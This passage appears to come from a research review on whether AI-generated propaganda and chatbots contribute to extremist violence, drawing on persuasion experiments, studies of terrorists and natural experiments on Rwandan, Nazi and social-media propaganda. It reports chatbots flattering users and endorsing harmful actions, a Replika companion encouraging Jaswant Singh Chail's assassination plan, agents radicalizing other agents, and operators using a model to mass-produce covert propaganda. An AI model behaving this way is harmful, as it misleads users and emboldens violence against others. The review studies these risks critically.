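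The claim about liberals depends mainly on 32 people who kept the same ratings but argued hard with the chatbot and defended their view more firmly afterwards. This suggests irritation, and perhaps greater confidence, but doesn't show that anyone's position became more extreme. The researchers also put everyone from "slightly liberal" to "extremely liberal" in one group, so the figures compare political sides and don't separate out people with extreme views.

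Other experiments suggest the opposite. In one, run after Kirk's death, the chatbot's arguments worked slightly better on people who began with a stronger belief in their conspiracy theory. The more realistic problem is that people leave the conversation. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of conversations that challenged their beliefs and three dropped out of conversations about pets, although the first group was only about twice as large. Those people had agreed to take part in a study. Committed extremists have less reason to stay and can easily find a chatbot that supports their views.

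### Chatbots that agree

Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. This could be worse than propaganda for someone with a grievance, because the person brings up the grievance and the chatbot agrees for as long as the person likes.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable chatbots made them less so. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased. One-sided facts caused the shift in views, while validation mostly made the conversations more enjoyable.

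Ordinary chatbots appear to be less of a problem. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a policy. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those without a chatbot. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, this benefit largely disappeared, but people ended up no further apart than those without one.

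The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot usually mentions something the user hadn't considered. The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest, since Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. The shift towards extremes came from chatbots set up to agree with the user. But most of the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied had nothing to do with politics or hatred of a group, and someone choosing an investment may be more open to a second opinion than someone with a grudge.

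The findings on grudges are more worrying. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or harm. After a single conversation about a personal conflict, participants who talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to make peace and more convinced that they were right than those who talked to a model that pushed back. This comparison doesn't show that people would have been better off with no chatbot.

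*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examines how chatbots respond to extremist views. The researchers sent prompts with antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant themes to ten chatbots and rated about 1,800 replies. Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180, compared with about one in 30 for mainstream chatbots. Companion chatbots, which offer simulated friendship or romance, were more likely than general-purpose ones to validate what the user said. As conversations went on, the mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale. The riskier replies usually endorsed a conspiracy theory and seldom called for violence outright.

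Dukić and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves, so they measured what an extremist would be told, not how it would affect them. The only evidence of the effect comes from individual cases. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Baele describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whose intense conversations with the companion chatbot Replika contributed to his resolve to attempt an assassination in Britain in 2021. Nobody can say whether he would have gone ahead without it, because someone who already has such a plan may look for a chatbot that won't object.

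### Text that fools experts

Extremist groups have their own slang, heroes and religious references, which outsiders easily get wrong. For a while it was unclear whether a language model could imitate their writing. McGuffie and Newhouse gave a first demonstration in 2020, in work that OpenAI commissioned, and Baele credits them with showing that a model could easily produce extremist text.

*Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, Naserian and Katz, 2025) reports a stricter test. Specialists in extremism judged the credibility of AI-generated paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines and posts in the style of incel forums, where men blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. The fakes scored highly and confused leading experts. Ordinary forum users may be no better at spotting them. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on three years of posts from a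 notoriously racist message board and had it post tens of thousands more there. According to Baele, the regular users took a long time to work out what was happening.

Credible text isn't necessarily persuasive. Baele and colleagues measured whether a text could pass as genuine, but even a perfect imitation of an unpersuasive magazine would be unpersuasive. The best guess from their result is that AI-written extremist text works about as well as human-written extremist text, which is roughly what Goldstein and colleagues found for foreign propaganda. The harm it could do would then depend on how much harm the human-written text does.

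But a group of five people could also use credible posts to make its forum look as if it had five hundred members, and a newcomer might take the apparent crowd as proof that the group's views are normal. Kilcher's experiment shows that this deception can work, but it didn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

### Models that radicalize other models

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) avoided risk to human participants by using simulated people instead. They told a small language model to play 3,309 people, using profiles from a large American survey, and had a second model try to make each character's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns of conversation. Every five turns, the character answered questions such as how much money it would give to the cause and whether it would go to war for it.

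The characters became more extreme on every measure, especially when the second model worked on a belief they already considered important. But the model playing them was probably just continuing the conversation in the direction it was going. The beliefs were mostly harmless, for example that retirement improves people's lives or that mountains are more inspiring than beaches, and it would be very strange for a person to become willing to fight a war over mountains. This makes it hard to link the result to the petition experiments, in which people who already agreed were the easiest to move to action.

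The characters also had no friends, job or fear of prison, and their answers had no consequences for them. So the simulation can suggest ideas to test on people, but it can't show whether any people would respond the same way, or how many. It is more informative about AI agents that act for a user, since another agent might persuade them to spend the user's money.

### What researchers can't safely test

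None of these experiments measured the effect of showing people a call to violence. The most direct method would be to give a random half of the participants real violent propaganda and track what they then thought and did, but if the propaganda worked, the researchers would have radicalized people. Even with conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used mock posts because they were unwilling to have participants publish anything, and they corrected the AI's false claims before anyone left. Such precautions protect participants but prevent researchers from measuring the effects of months of uncorrected exposure.

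Researchers can reduce the danger of experiments on extremist persuasion by using milder messages, asking about attitudes instead of acts, or testing arguments against extremism instead of for it. Each of these changes makes the experiment a less direct test of whether AI can persuade people towards extremism or into action. Researchers could also exclude anyone who seems vulnerable, but those are the people violent propaganda is most likely to affect.

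Measuring violence itself would be impossible in practice because it is so rare. Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 would commit an act of extremist violence in the following year, and that a set of messages doubled this to 2. These numbers are only an illustration. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, each half of the experiment would need about this many people:

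*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.00001 + 0.00002) / 0.00001² ≈ 2.4 million

The largest persuasion experiment had about 77,000 participants. If the messages doubled the risk of violence, an experiment large enough to show this would cause about 24 additional violent acts.

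## How do people come to commit extremist violence?

Researchers can't run an experiment that might turn people violent, so they mostly study people who have already committed extremist violence, or survey the public about support for it. They have several theories about why a few people go on to commit violence, and these differ on how much propaganda matters.

### What the theories predict about propaganda

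The two pyramids separate opinion from action, which implies that propaganda will create far more sympathisers than attackers. But they don't explain why anyone moves between their levels. *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2008) proposes twelve mechanisms that radicalize individuals, groups or whole populations. In ten of them, people who identify with a group react to a perceived threat to it. If this is right, propaganda works by making people feel that their group is under attack, and it should work best during a real conflict.

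People's beliefs about what others think may matter too. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) call for more attention to perceptions of mass opinion, which can encourage or discourage political violence. If so, a forum full of fake members could encourage violence among existing supporters of a cause without changing anyone's mind about the cause itself, an effect that persuasion experiments miss.

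Other accounts start with a grievance. Someone feels that they or their group have been wronged, and propagandists tell them who is to blame and what to do about it. On these accounts, propaganda works only on people who already feel wronged. It doesn't have to be false, since propagandists often pick out and share real news reports of attacks on the group.

In accounts based on social ties, which draw on criminology, people learn from those around them that a behaviour is acceptable, copy it, and continue if others approve. The same video should then have much more effect when a friend sends and praises it than when it appears in a feed. A fourth group of theories emphasises personal crisis, such as losing a job or being humiliated, which can leave someone looking for a way to matter again. These theories predict that propaganda will have no effect on most people most of the time. More of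 it would help a movement only if vulnerable people had previously had trouble finding any.

### What violent extremists have in common

The 2021 review of risk factors by Wolfowicz and colleagues allows a rough check of these theories. It estimates how strongly each factor correlates with radical attitudes, meaning support for political violence, and with radical behaviour, which includes terrorism and lesser political violence. Dashes mark factors with no comparable estimate in the review.

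| Factor | Correlation with attitudes | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Previous time in prison | – | 0.63 |
| Recent job loss | – | 0.37 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Online contact with extremists | – | 0.31 |
| Friends involved in crime or extremism | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.30 |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.19 |
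| Sense of injustice | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| More education | −0.07 | −0.04 |

Radical attitudes account for only about 9 percent of the variation in radical behaviour, a figure obtained by squaring the correlation between the two. A person's friends predict violence about as well as their beliefs do. These findings support the accounts based on social ties and suggest that violence is hard to predict from opinions alone.

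Grievance is more closely related to what people say they would do than to what they do. Anger correlates at 0.40 with a stated willingness to use violence, and the feeling that one's group is worse off than others correlates at 0.36. Anger's correlation with actual behaviour is only 0.20, which could be due to chance. So grievance may make people willing to use violence without being enough to make them do it, although different studies measured the two outcomes.

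The high figures for job loss and for prison each come from only two samples. Job loss fits the crisis theories, but someone with a criminal record and poor self-control is also more likely to lose a job. None of these correlations shows that changing the factor would prevent violence.

### Seeing propaganda and looking for it

*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) pooled 4 experiments and 49 observational studies. The experiments exposed people once to potentially radicalizing material and then measured their support for violence. On average, support rose by 0.08 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, a hypothetical but realistic figure, that would be a rise of 1.6 points.

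The rise could easily be due to chance, and the average combines conflicting results. Eight of the twelve samples gave an effect of 0.19, while the other four, whose results came from statistical models, gave −0.10. People with aggressive personalities reacted slightly more, at 0.13. But only one of the four experiments used real extremist propaganda, a six-minute Islamic State video. The others used political messages, news stories and clips from action films. The experiments suggest that a single exposure does little, but they can't rule out a larger effect from a year of daily viewing.

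The observational studies found stronger relationships. They distinguish passive exposure (coming across radical content) from active exposure (seeking it out or engaging with it).

| Exposure | Correlation with attitudes | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Passive exposure to radical content online | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Active exposure to radical content online | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Time spent online | 0.05 | – |
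| Watching television | 0.01 | – |

These estimates for behaviour are large for this field, close to the figure for low self-control. However, the 0.23 for passive exposure comes from four results, two of which measured general social media use. The two that measured radical content gave 0.17. The estimates may also depend on the kind of study. Comparisons of terrorists with other people gave 0.13, whereas surveys that asked people about their own political violence gave 0.32. That gap could be due to chance, or it could arise because people who exaggerate their violence in a questionnaire also exaggerate what they have watched.

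### Which came first?

A correlation between propaganda and extremism could arise even if propaganda had no effect, because people choose what to watch. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 already support political violence. Eighty of them watch extremist videos, and so do 90 of the other 900, mostly out of curiosity. Of the 170 viewers, 47 percent support violence, compared with 2 percent of everyone else, even though the videos changed no one's views.

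People who are already extremist may seek out propaganda, which researchers call selection. Researchers could detect it by following people over time to see whether the viewing or the extremism came first, but only two of the studies in the media review did so. Nearly all the rest asked about both at the same time. Wolfowicz and colleagues say that extremism may be as likely to lead people to propaganda as propaganda is to lead them to extremism.

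A third factor could also explain both. Young men who crave excitement may be more likely to watch beheading videos and to get into fights, whether or not the videos affect them. The review's figures for general media use provide slight support for this. Simple correlations with radical attitudes averaged 0.11, but results that controlled for other characteristics averaged zero.

People who seek out extremist material are more likely to be committed already than people who come across it passively, because someone who searches for an extremist group's magazine usually has a reason to. Studies of passive exposure should therefore have less of a selection problem, but much exposure that seems accidental happens because social media feeds show people more of what they have already watched.

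Propaganda can still do harm when people seek it out because they are already committed. It may reassure them that others agree, or give them a reason to act now. Risk factors usually correlate more strongly with radical attitudes than with radical behaviour, but exposure to radical content online correlates about equally with both. Wolfowicz and colleagues take this as a sign, though not proof, that such content may help turn existing beliefs into action. That would fit the petition experiments, where chatbots got extra signatures mostly from people who already agreed.

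### What convicted terrorists did online

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) traces the online activity of 223 terrorists, nearly all of them convicted in the UK between 1990 and 2014, through court documents and news reports. It found relevant activity in 61 percent of cases. Fifty-four percent had learned something online about what they intended to do, 44 percent had extremist media, and 32 percent had used online resources to prepare an attack.

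Only 14 percent, or about 31 people, apparently chose violence after seeing something online. One of them, Roshonara Choudhry, stabbed a British member of parliament in May 2010. She told police that one video had made her understand that women also had a duty to fight. She reached that conclusion in April and began preparing soon afterwards.

Choudhry's account is about as direct as evidence of propaganda's influence gets, but attackers don't always know why they acted, and they may prefer to give a noble reason rather than an embarrassing one. Gill and colleagues could seldom tell how long people took to decide after seeing such material, or how much of it they had already seen. The researchers also had to count missing information as a "no", so the real share could be higher than 14 percent.

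Most of these terrorists also knew other extremists in person. Sixty-two percent had links to a wider network, and those who had learned online had 4.4 times the odds of face-to-face contact with such a network compared with those who had not. Gill and colleagues concluded that many people went online to reinforce their beliefs rather than change them. If so, the internet mostly adds to personal contact, and propaganda alone is seldom enough.

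*Identifying distinct types of internet use* (Schumann, Kenyon and Binder, 2025) draws on better records. It analyses confidential risk assessments of 377 people convicted of terrorism or related offences in England and Wales, which psychologists and probation officers wrote between 2010 and 2021. Of the 377, 109 had planned or carried out an attack, and the authorities stopped 78 of these 109 beforehand.

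| Internet use | People | Planned or carried out an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up targets or attack methods, usually along with ideology | 33 | 86% |
| Only read or watched ideological material | 67 | 30% |
| Posted propaganda or talked to other extremists | 275 | 21% |

The groups had similar ratings for commitment to the cause and readiness to offend, but those who had looked up practical information were rated more capable than those who posted or talked. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence that instructions matter more than propaganda.

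However, looking up a target is part of planning an attack, so it is not surprising that most people who did it were planning one. The classification also exaggerates the contrast, because it puts anyone who had posted or talked to other extremists in the last group, including 48 people who had also looked up practical information. The last group also includes people whose only offence was posting terrorist propaganda, which is a crime in Britain, and this lowers the group's share of attackers. The difference in capability was no longer clear when Schumann and colleagues looked separately at people who had radicalized mainly online and at those who had also met extremists in person, though those groups were small.

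The study shows which behaviour should worry the police, but it can't show whether the information made anyone more dangerous. An earlier analysis of the same prison records, summarised by Schumann and colleagues, is more relevant to propaganda. People who had radicalized mainly or entirely online were less committed, less capable and less intent on offending than those who had met other extremists in person. The online group made up 59 percent of those sentenced between 2019 and 2021. Online propaganda may therefore be producing a growing number of offenders who are less dangerous on average.

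Some researchers think the internet has also made radicalization faster. In PIRUS, a START database of extremists in the United States, the time between first contact with extremist ideas and action appears to have shortened as social media has spread. But it is hard to tell from news reports and court files when someone first took an interest in an ideology. Earlier extremists might have held their views privately for years, whereas someone who posts about them leaves a dated record. Public posts also help the police make arrests sooner, which shortens the recorded time even if no one radicalized faster. And even if people do radicalize faster, that doesn't mean more of them become violent.

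### Why warning signs mostly flag harmless people

Even a very good predictor of violence flags mostly people who will never be violent, because violence is so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 people in a city of a million will commit extremist violence in the next few years, and that a warning sign, such as repeatedly seeking out violent propaganda, appears in 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. That sign would be a much stronger predictor than any in the reviews, yet it would flag about 10,000 other people along with 9 of the 10.

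The sign picks out 9 of the 10 future attackers. But it also picks out 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. The chance that someone with the sign will be violent is therefore:

9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100

The police would have to investigate more than a thousand people for each attacker they found. Starting with a higher-risk group helps, but most of the people flagged would still be harmless. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 people with radical beliefs will be violent, the top of the range researchers give. The sign would be more common among harmless people in this group than among the general public, because many radicals seek out propaganda. If 20 percent of the harmless people have the sign, it flags 1,980 of them along with 90 of the 100 future attackers, so only about 4 percent of those flagged will be violent.

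This is also why the 86 percent figure from Schumann and colleagues doesn't apply to the public. Everyone in their sample had been convicted, and 29 percent had planned or carried out an attack. Outside prison, most people who read about terrorist attacks are students, journalists or just curious. The risk assessments used in practice tend to add to the problem by giving every factor the same weight, which Wolfowicz and colleagues say can produce many false alarms and stigmatise whole communities.

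### Can a chatbot take the place of a friend?

If people become violent largely through other people, an important weakness of written propaganda is that it can't respond to a reader's loneliness or tell him that he is brave. A chatbot can at least imitate this personal attention by replying at any hour, remembering what the user has said and often approving of it. In accounts based on social ties, approval keeps a behaviour going.

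But besides approving, a militant friend can introduce someone to a group, join them in an attack and make it shameful to back out. A chatbot can do little of this, and it can't provide a real group to belong to, which most of McCauley and Moskalenko's mechanisms depend on. The figure of 0.31 for online contact with extremists shows that such contact can matter, but those contacts were human. The evidence on attachment to online networks in general is weaker. In the media review, this attachment had a correlation of 0.20 with radical attitudes, which fell to 0.07 when a single result was left out.

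The best-known case is still that of Jaswant Singh Chail. In the weeks before British police arrested him on Christmas Day 2021, he exchanged more than 5,000 messages with his Replika companion, which he treated as a girlfriend. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed and went on to encourage him. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The judge found that Chail had murderous thoughts and acted on them before he became psychotic.

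Chail's case fits almost every theory. He wanted revenge for a colonial massacre in 1919, a grievance on behalf of a group. He was isolated and mentally ill, and his chatbot companion approved of his plan. A single case can't show which of these factors mattered, but it does prove that a commercial chatbot could encourage someone who described a plan to kill, which is reason enough to fix the product.

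One case also can't show how common the problem is. If one in ten young men uses an AI companion, about one in ten young male attackers will have used one even if companions have no effect. Researchers would need to know whether attackers use companions more than similar people who don't attack. Even if they do, companions might not be the cause, because loneliness could lead someone to both a companion and an extremist group.

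In 2025 and 2026, the debate about AI companions has mostly been about suicide and emotional dependence. A California law of October 2025, for example, requires companies that offer companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The evidence on extremism is thinner and, apart from single cases such as Chail's, doesn't cover the effect on users. A companion could also reduce the danger by making someone less lonely, and therefore less interested in joining a violent group, or by suggesting that they get help. Nobody has measured whether companions reduce violence in either way.

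The encouragement Chail received doesn't fit neatly into a comparison of propaganda with instructions. No movement wrote it to win supporters, and it didn't tell him how to carry out the attack. But he already had a plan when he received it, and approval or an objection might have made a difference at that point. If AI companions do contribute to violence, the number of users in that position matters much more than the number of messages they exchange.

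## Has mass propaganda increased violence before?

The best evidence that small effects on many people can lead to attacks comes from economists' studies of real episodes in which whole populations heard or read hateful messages and violence was common enough to count. Persuasion experiments are far too small to detect violence, and interviews with attackers can't establish what they would have done without propaganda.

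### Accidents as experiments

Comparing places with more and less propaganda runs into the selection problem again, because a hateful radio station attracts more listeners where people are already hostile. Researchers therefore look for places where exposure differs for a reason unrelated to hatred, such as terrain. If two villages are equally far from a transmitter but a hill blocks the signal to one, that village can serve as a control for the other. A technical failure that temporarily cuts people off from a website can allow a similar comparison.

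These natural experiments are weaker than real ones because nobody assigned the villages at random. Researchers have to argue that the hill affected violence only through the radio signal, and check whether the two sets of villages were alike in other ways. But they can measure actual violence instead of survey answers.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized Rwanda's government led a campaign to wipe out the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and many civilians killed at least 500,000 people. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had set up the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them.

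Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used differences in radio reception caused by Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the station caused. He calculated what share of each of 1,065 villages the signal could reach, then compared villages within the same district, allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitters. He measured participation by counting the people in each village whom community courts later prosecuted for violence.

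In the analysis with the most controls, villages with full coverage had about 62 percent more participants than villages with none. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from about 2 to 157 percent more. Most villages had poor reception, and the signal reached only 19 percent of the average village, so the station's share of the national total is much smaller.

| Violence | People prosecuted | Share attributed to RTLM |
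|---|---|---|
| Organised, mostly by militias | 77,269 | 29.0% |
| Less organised, by other civilians | 432,557 | 6.5% |
| Total | 509,826 | 9.9% |

The total is about 51,000 people, with a plausible range of roughly 9,000 to 93,000. Yanagizawa-Drott also estimates 50,000 deaths, but calls that figure speculative because it assumes that deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions.

Most of RTLM's effect on militia violence came through neighbouring villages. More people joined militia violence in a village when more of the population within 10 kilometres could hear the station. Without this spillover, the station would account for only 7.7 percent of militia participants. Perpetrators described gangs arriving from nearby hills and pressing local men to join, which would explain how a broadcast could lead to violence in places it never reached.

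Yanagizawa-Drott ran two checks. In a household survey from 1999 and 2000, mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, mainly sons, which fits with the killers mostly targeting males. He also found no clear effect from reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect nearly as large as RTLM's.

### Was the radio really to blame?

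In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular idea that RTLM drove the genocide. He points out that killing took place across the country, including areas the station probably didn't reach, and that most of it was over by mid-May, when the broadcasts became consistently inflammatory. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. Of the 176 who answered a question about whether radio had led them to take part, about 85 percent said no, and nobody named it as their most important reason. Most said an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person.

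The survey is the strongest part of this critique. The argument about timing depends partly on 34 translated transcripts, only four of them from the first month, when most of the killing happened. Richards, Baele and Coan (2019), in *Studying “Radio Machete”*, consider that sample inadequate and say researchers have paid too little attention to Radio Rwanda. Straus also had no reliable map of RTLM's range, so he compared the spread of violence with four guesses at that range.

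Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than it seems. Both reject the idea that radio turned a peaceful population into killers. About 15 percent of the perpetrators who answered said radio led them to take part, which is close to Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 percent, although the two figures measure different things. A man whom a militia leader recruited at his door would also truthfully say radio had not persuaded him, even if it had persuaded the leader. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), a later version of Straus's critique, concludes that radio had "conditional and marginal effects", emboldening hardliners and reinforcing in-person recruitment.

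Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, raises a different objection, that reception in a village may be a poor guide to who listened. People carried radios to work, gathered where the signal was good and passed on what they had heard. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then climbed down to tell his neighbours. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also tested whether reception helps predict which of two villages had more violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's model was right 64.4 percent of the time with reception included and 64.5 percent without it.

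So reception explains very little of the difference in violence between villages, but it could still have had an effect. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that it added 12 percent to participation between typical villages, and an effect of that size could easily be hard to detect among the other reasons some villages were more violent than others. Errors in measuring who listened would also usually make an effect look smaller, unless they were linked to violence in some other way.

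Danning also cites a study by Nyseth Brehm that compared whole districts and found no link between RTLM coverage and killing. Comparing districts loses the main advantage of Yanagizawa-Drott's design, which is that it uses differences in coverage between nearby villages. Only those differences are close to accidental, because the station's founders chose where to put the transmitters. The 10 percent figure is still the best available estimate, but it comes from one country and its range is wide.

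### Radio under the Nazis

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals to study how radio affected support for democracy before and after Hitler took power. While the democratic government controlled the radio and broadcast news favourable to itself, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places with good reception. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over the same transmitters. Adena and colleagues found that the effect reversed within five weeks, and radio raised the Nazi vote in the March election.

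This reversal is good evidence that the content mattered, since access to radio alone could hardly have pushed voters in both directions. After the Nazis consolidated power, radio helped them recruit party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Denouncing someone isn't a physical attack, but it could expose them to state violence.

The broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had historically been strong, and reduced support for antisemitic policies where it had been weak. An average across the whole country would hide both effects. So a propagandist who reaches more people doesn't necessarily gain more support.

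### Facebook and attacks on refugees

Social media is a closer match to AI-written posts. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) studied attacks on refugees in Germany, where about a million had recently arrived. They used the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, to measure how much people were posting about refugees each week. They measured local exposure by the share of a town's population active on the page.

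A 2019 draft by Müller and Schwarz covers 3,335 incidents across 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. About two-thirds were damage to refugees' homes, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson. When posts about refugees increased, attacks rose most in towns with many AfD users. Posts about other subjects, such as the European Union, didn't predict attacks. The link was weaker in weeks when other news, such as the Brexit vote or a football championship, competed for attention.

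Towns with many AfD users may already have been more hostile to refugees. To address this, Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks with nationwide Facebook outages and at local internet outages, and found that the link between anti-refugee posts and attacks disappeared during them. They got similar results when they measured Facebook use by the number of people active on the German page for Nutella, a chocolate spread with fans of every political view.

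Euronews (2018) reported doubts about the first draft's data and lack of peer review. An economics journal has since published the study, but some of its evidence is still thin. The summary figures in the 2019 draft imply only about 300 cases of a municipality losing its internet for a week, which would include about two attacks at the average rate. The real number could be higher if the outages happened in larger towns, but the result must still depend on few attacks. The national Facebook outages are stronger evidence because they affected about nine of the 111 weeks, which would include about 270 attacks at the average rate. However, something else could have been different about those nine weeks.

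Besides hiding propaganda, a Facebook outage stops people from organising a protest outside a refugee home or seeing that their friends approve of one. So the study is better evidence about the platform as a whole than about how persuasive posts are. Müller and Schwarz say that social media spreads hatred that has other causes and doesn't create attacks "out of thin air".

A later study is more useful for judging what extra posts might do, because the platforms stayed online and only the content changed. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) examined a German law that fines platforms for failing to remove hateful posts. Posts became less hateful, and attacks on refugees fell by about 1 percentage point more in towns where exposure to far-right social media was one standard deviation above average than in towns with average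 exposure. Changing how much hateful content people see seems to affect violence only slightly, but the law removed only some of that content, so a larger change could have a larger effect.

### Finding each other in Russia

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) relies on chance differences in how widely Russian cities adopted VK, the country's counterpart to Facebook. VK's founder studied at St Petersburg State University, and many of the first users were fellow students. Cities that happened to send more students there while he was there later had more VK users.

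More VK users led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling had been strong before VK existed. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers than for those with one, which suggests VK helped people with similar views find each other and act together. In a survey experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues also found signs of persuasion, mainly among young and less educated people.

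VK carried more than propaganda. If it contributed to violence mainly by helping violent people meet, more posts would add little once those people were in touch. That explanation fits the research on individual attackers, many of whom knew other extremists.

### A campaign with no measurable effect

Some studies find no effect. Danning cites research that found no link between access to West German television and protests in East Germany. The negative result most relevant to AI propaganda concerns Russia's covert Twitter campaign during the 2016 US election, in which people posed as ordinary Americans.

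In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users before and during the last months of the campaign and worked out which Russian posts could have appeared in their feeds. They found no measurable relationship between exposure to these posts and changes in users' political attitudes or voting. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and it was concentrated among strong Republicans, who had little reason to change their vote. Users also saw far more posts from news organisations and politicians than from the Russian accounts.

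This study couldn't compare people whose exposure differed by chance, so it can't rule out a small effect. It also measured attitudes and votes, not violence. A sample of 1,500 people would probably include no future attackers, and the few heavily exposed users might matter more than the average user. But the study shows that a government can put out a lot of propaganda without moving opinion much, because most of it reaches few people or people who already agree.

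### Would it work for a fringe group with AI?

The government backed RTLM. After the coup in April 1994, the station told listeners that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that Hutus who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A fringe group in a stable democracy can't make such promises or threats believable, however many posts a model writes for it. Its supporters can expect the police to pursue them. This would be different if officials repeated the group's message, or if the state itself used AI to incite violence.

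Smaller attacks don't require state backing, though. The AfD was in opposition during the German study, and most of the incidents were property damage. A fringe group's propaganda is therefore more likely to contribute to violence like that in Germany than to anything on the scale of Rwanda.

Such a group can more easily find people who are already hostile. Existing hostility mattered in Nazi Germany and in Russia, and Danning cites an American study in which broadband access increased racial hate crimes only in areas with more racism. A radio station broadcasts to everyone in range, including people it may put off. An online group can post where people already share its views and avoid some of the backlash that Nazi radio provoked. AI makes it easier to write for many such audiences in their own languages.

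Hostility may also need a crisis before it turns into violence. Rwanda was in a civil war and its president had just been assassinated, and attacks in Germany rose during a sudden influx of refugees. A fringe group can't usually cause events like these, but a language model would let it respond to one with propaganda within minutes, before reliable news is available.

Rival sources of information seem to weaken propaganda. In rural Rwanda, few people read newspapers, and most got their news only from radio. RTLM's effect was about half as large in areas where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was 6 percentage points higher, perhaps because more people there could read other news. Almost anyone who sees AI propaganda today can check it against other sources, but people in an extremist channel may not bother. Müller and Schwarz found that right-wing posts covered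 a narrower range of topics than news reports did, and used more loaded language.

Coordination is the hardest condition for AI to meet. Militia violence in Rwanda rose sharply only once RTLM reached a large share of a village, possibly because men were more willing to join when they knew that others had heard the same call. Fake accounts might give real supporters the confidence to act if those supporters already have somewhere to meet, but the accounts cannot go door to door or join a crowd.

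These studies mostly compare people who could receive a station or use a network with people who couldn't. A group that starts using a language model usually adds posts to feeds that are already full, so even where every condition holds, the studies don't measure what AI adds.

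## What have influence operations and extremist groups done with language models?

States and extremist groups have used language models to make propaganda. Reports usually give the amount they produced, because that is easiest to count. But propaganda that nobody reads does no harm, so it also matters how many people saw it and whether it changed what anyone thought or did.

### A Russian website before and after AI

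A Russian influence operation ran DC Weekly, a professionally designed website that posed as an American news site and had invented journalists. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other outlets, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the outlets' names with their own site's. On 20 September, they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. Researchers could date the switch because one article published that day included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

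*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after its switch to AI, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day with AI. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before the drop as their baseline.

AI probably helped the operators more by widening their choice of material than by saving writing time, since copying an article already took seconds. They had relied on a few very partisan sites whose stories already had the right slant. With AI, they could have the model translate a story from Fox News or Russian state media, or make it more cynical about NATO and the US government. The model also scored stories for importance, which presumably helped the operators choose.

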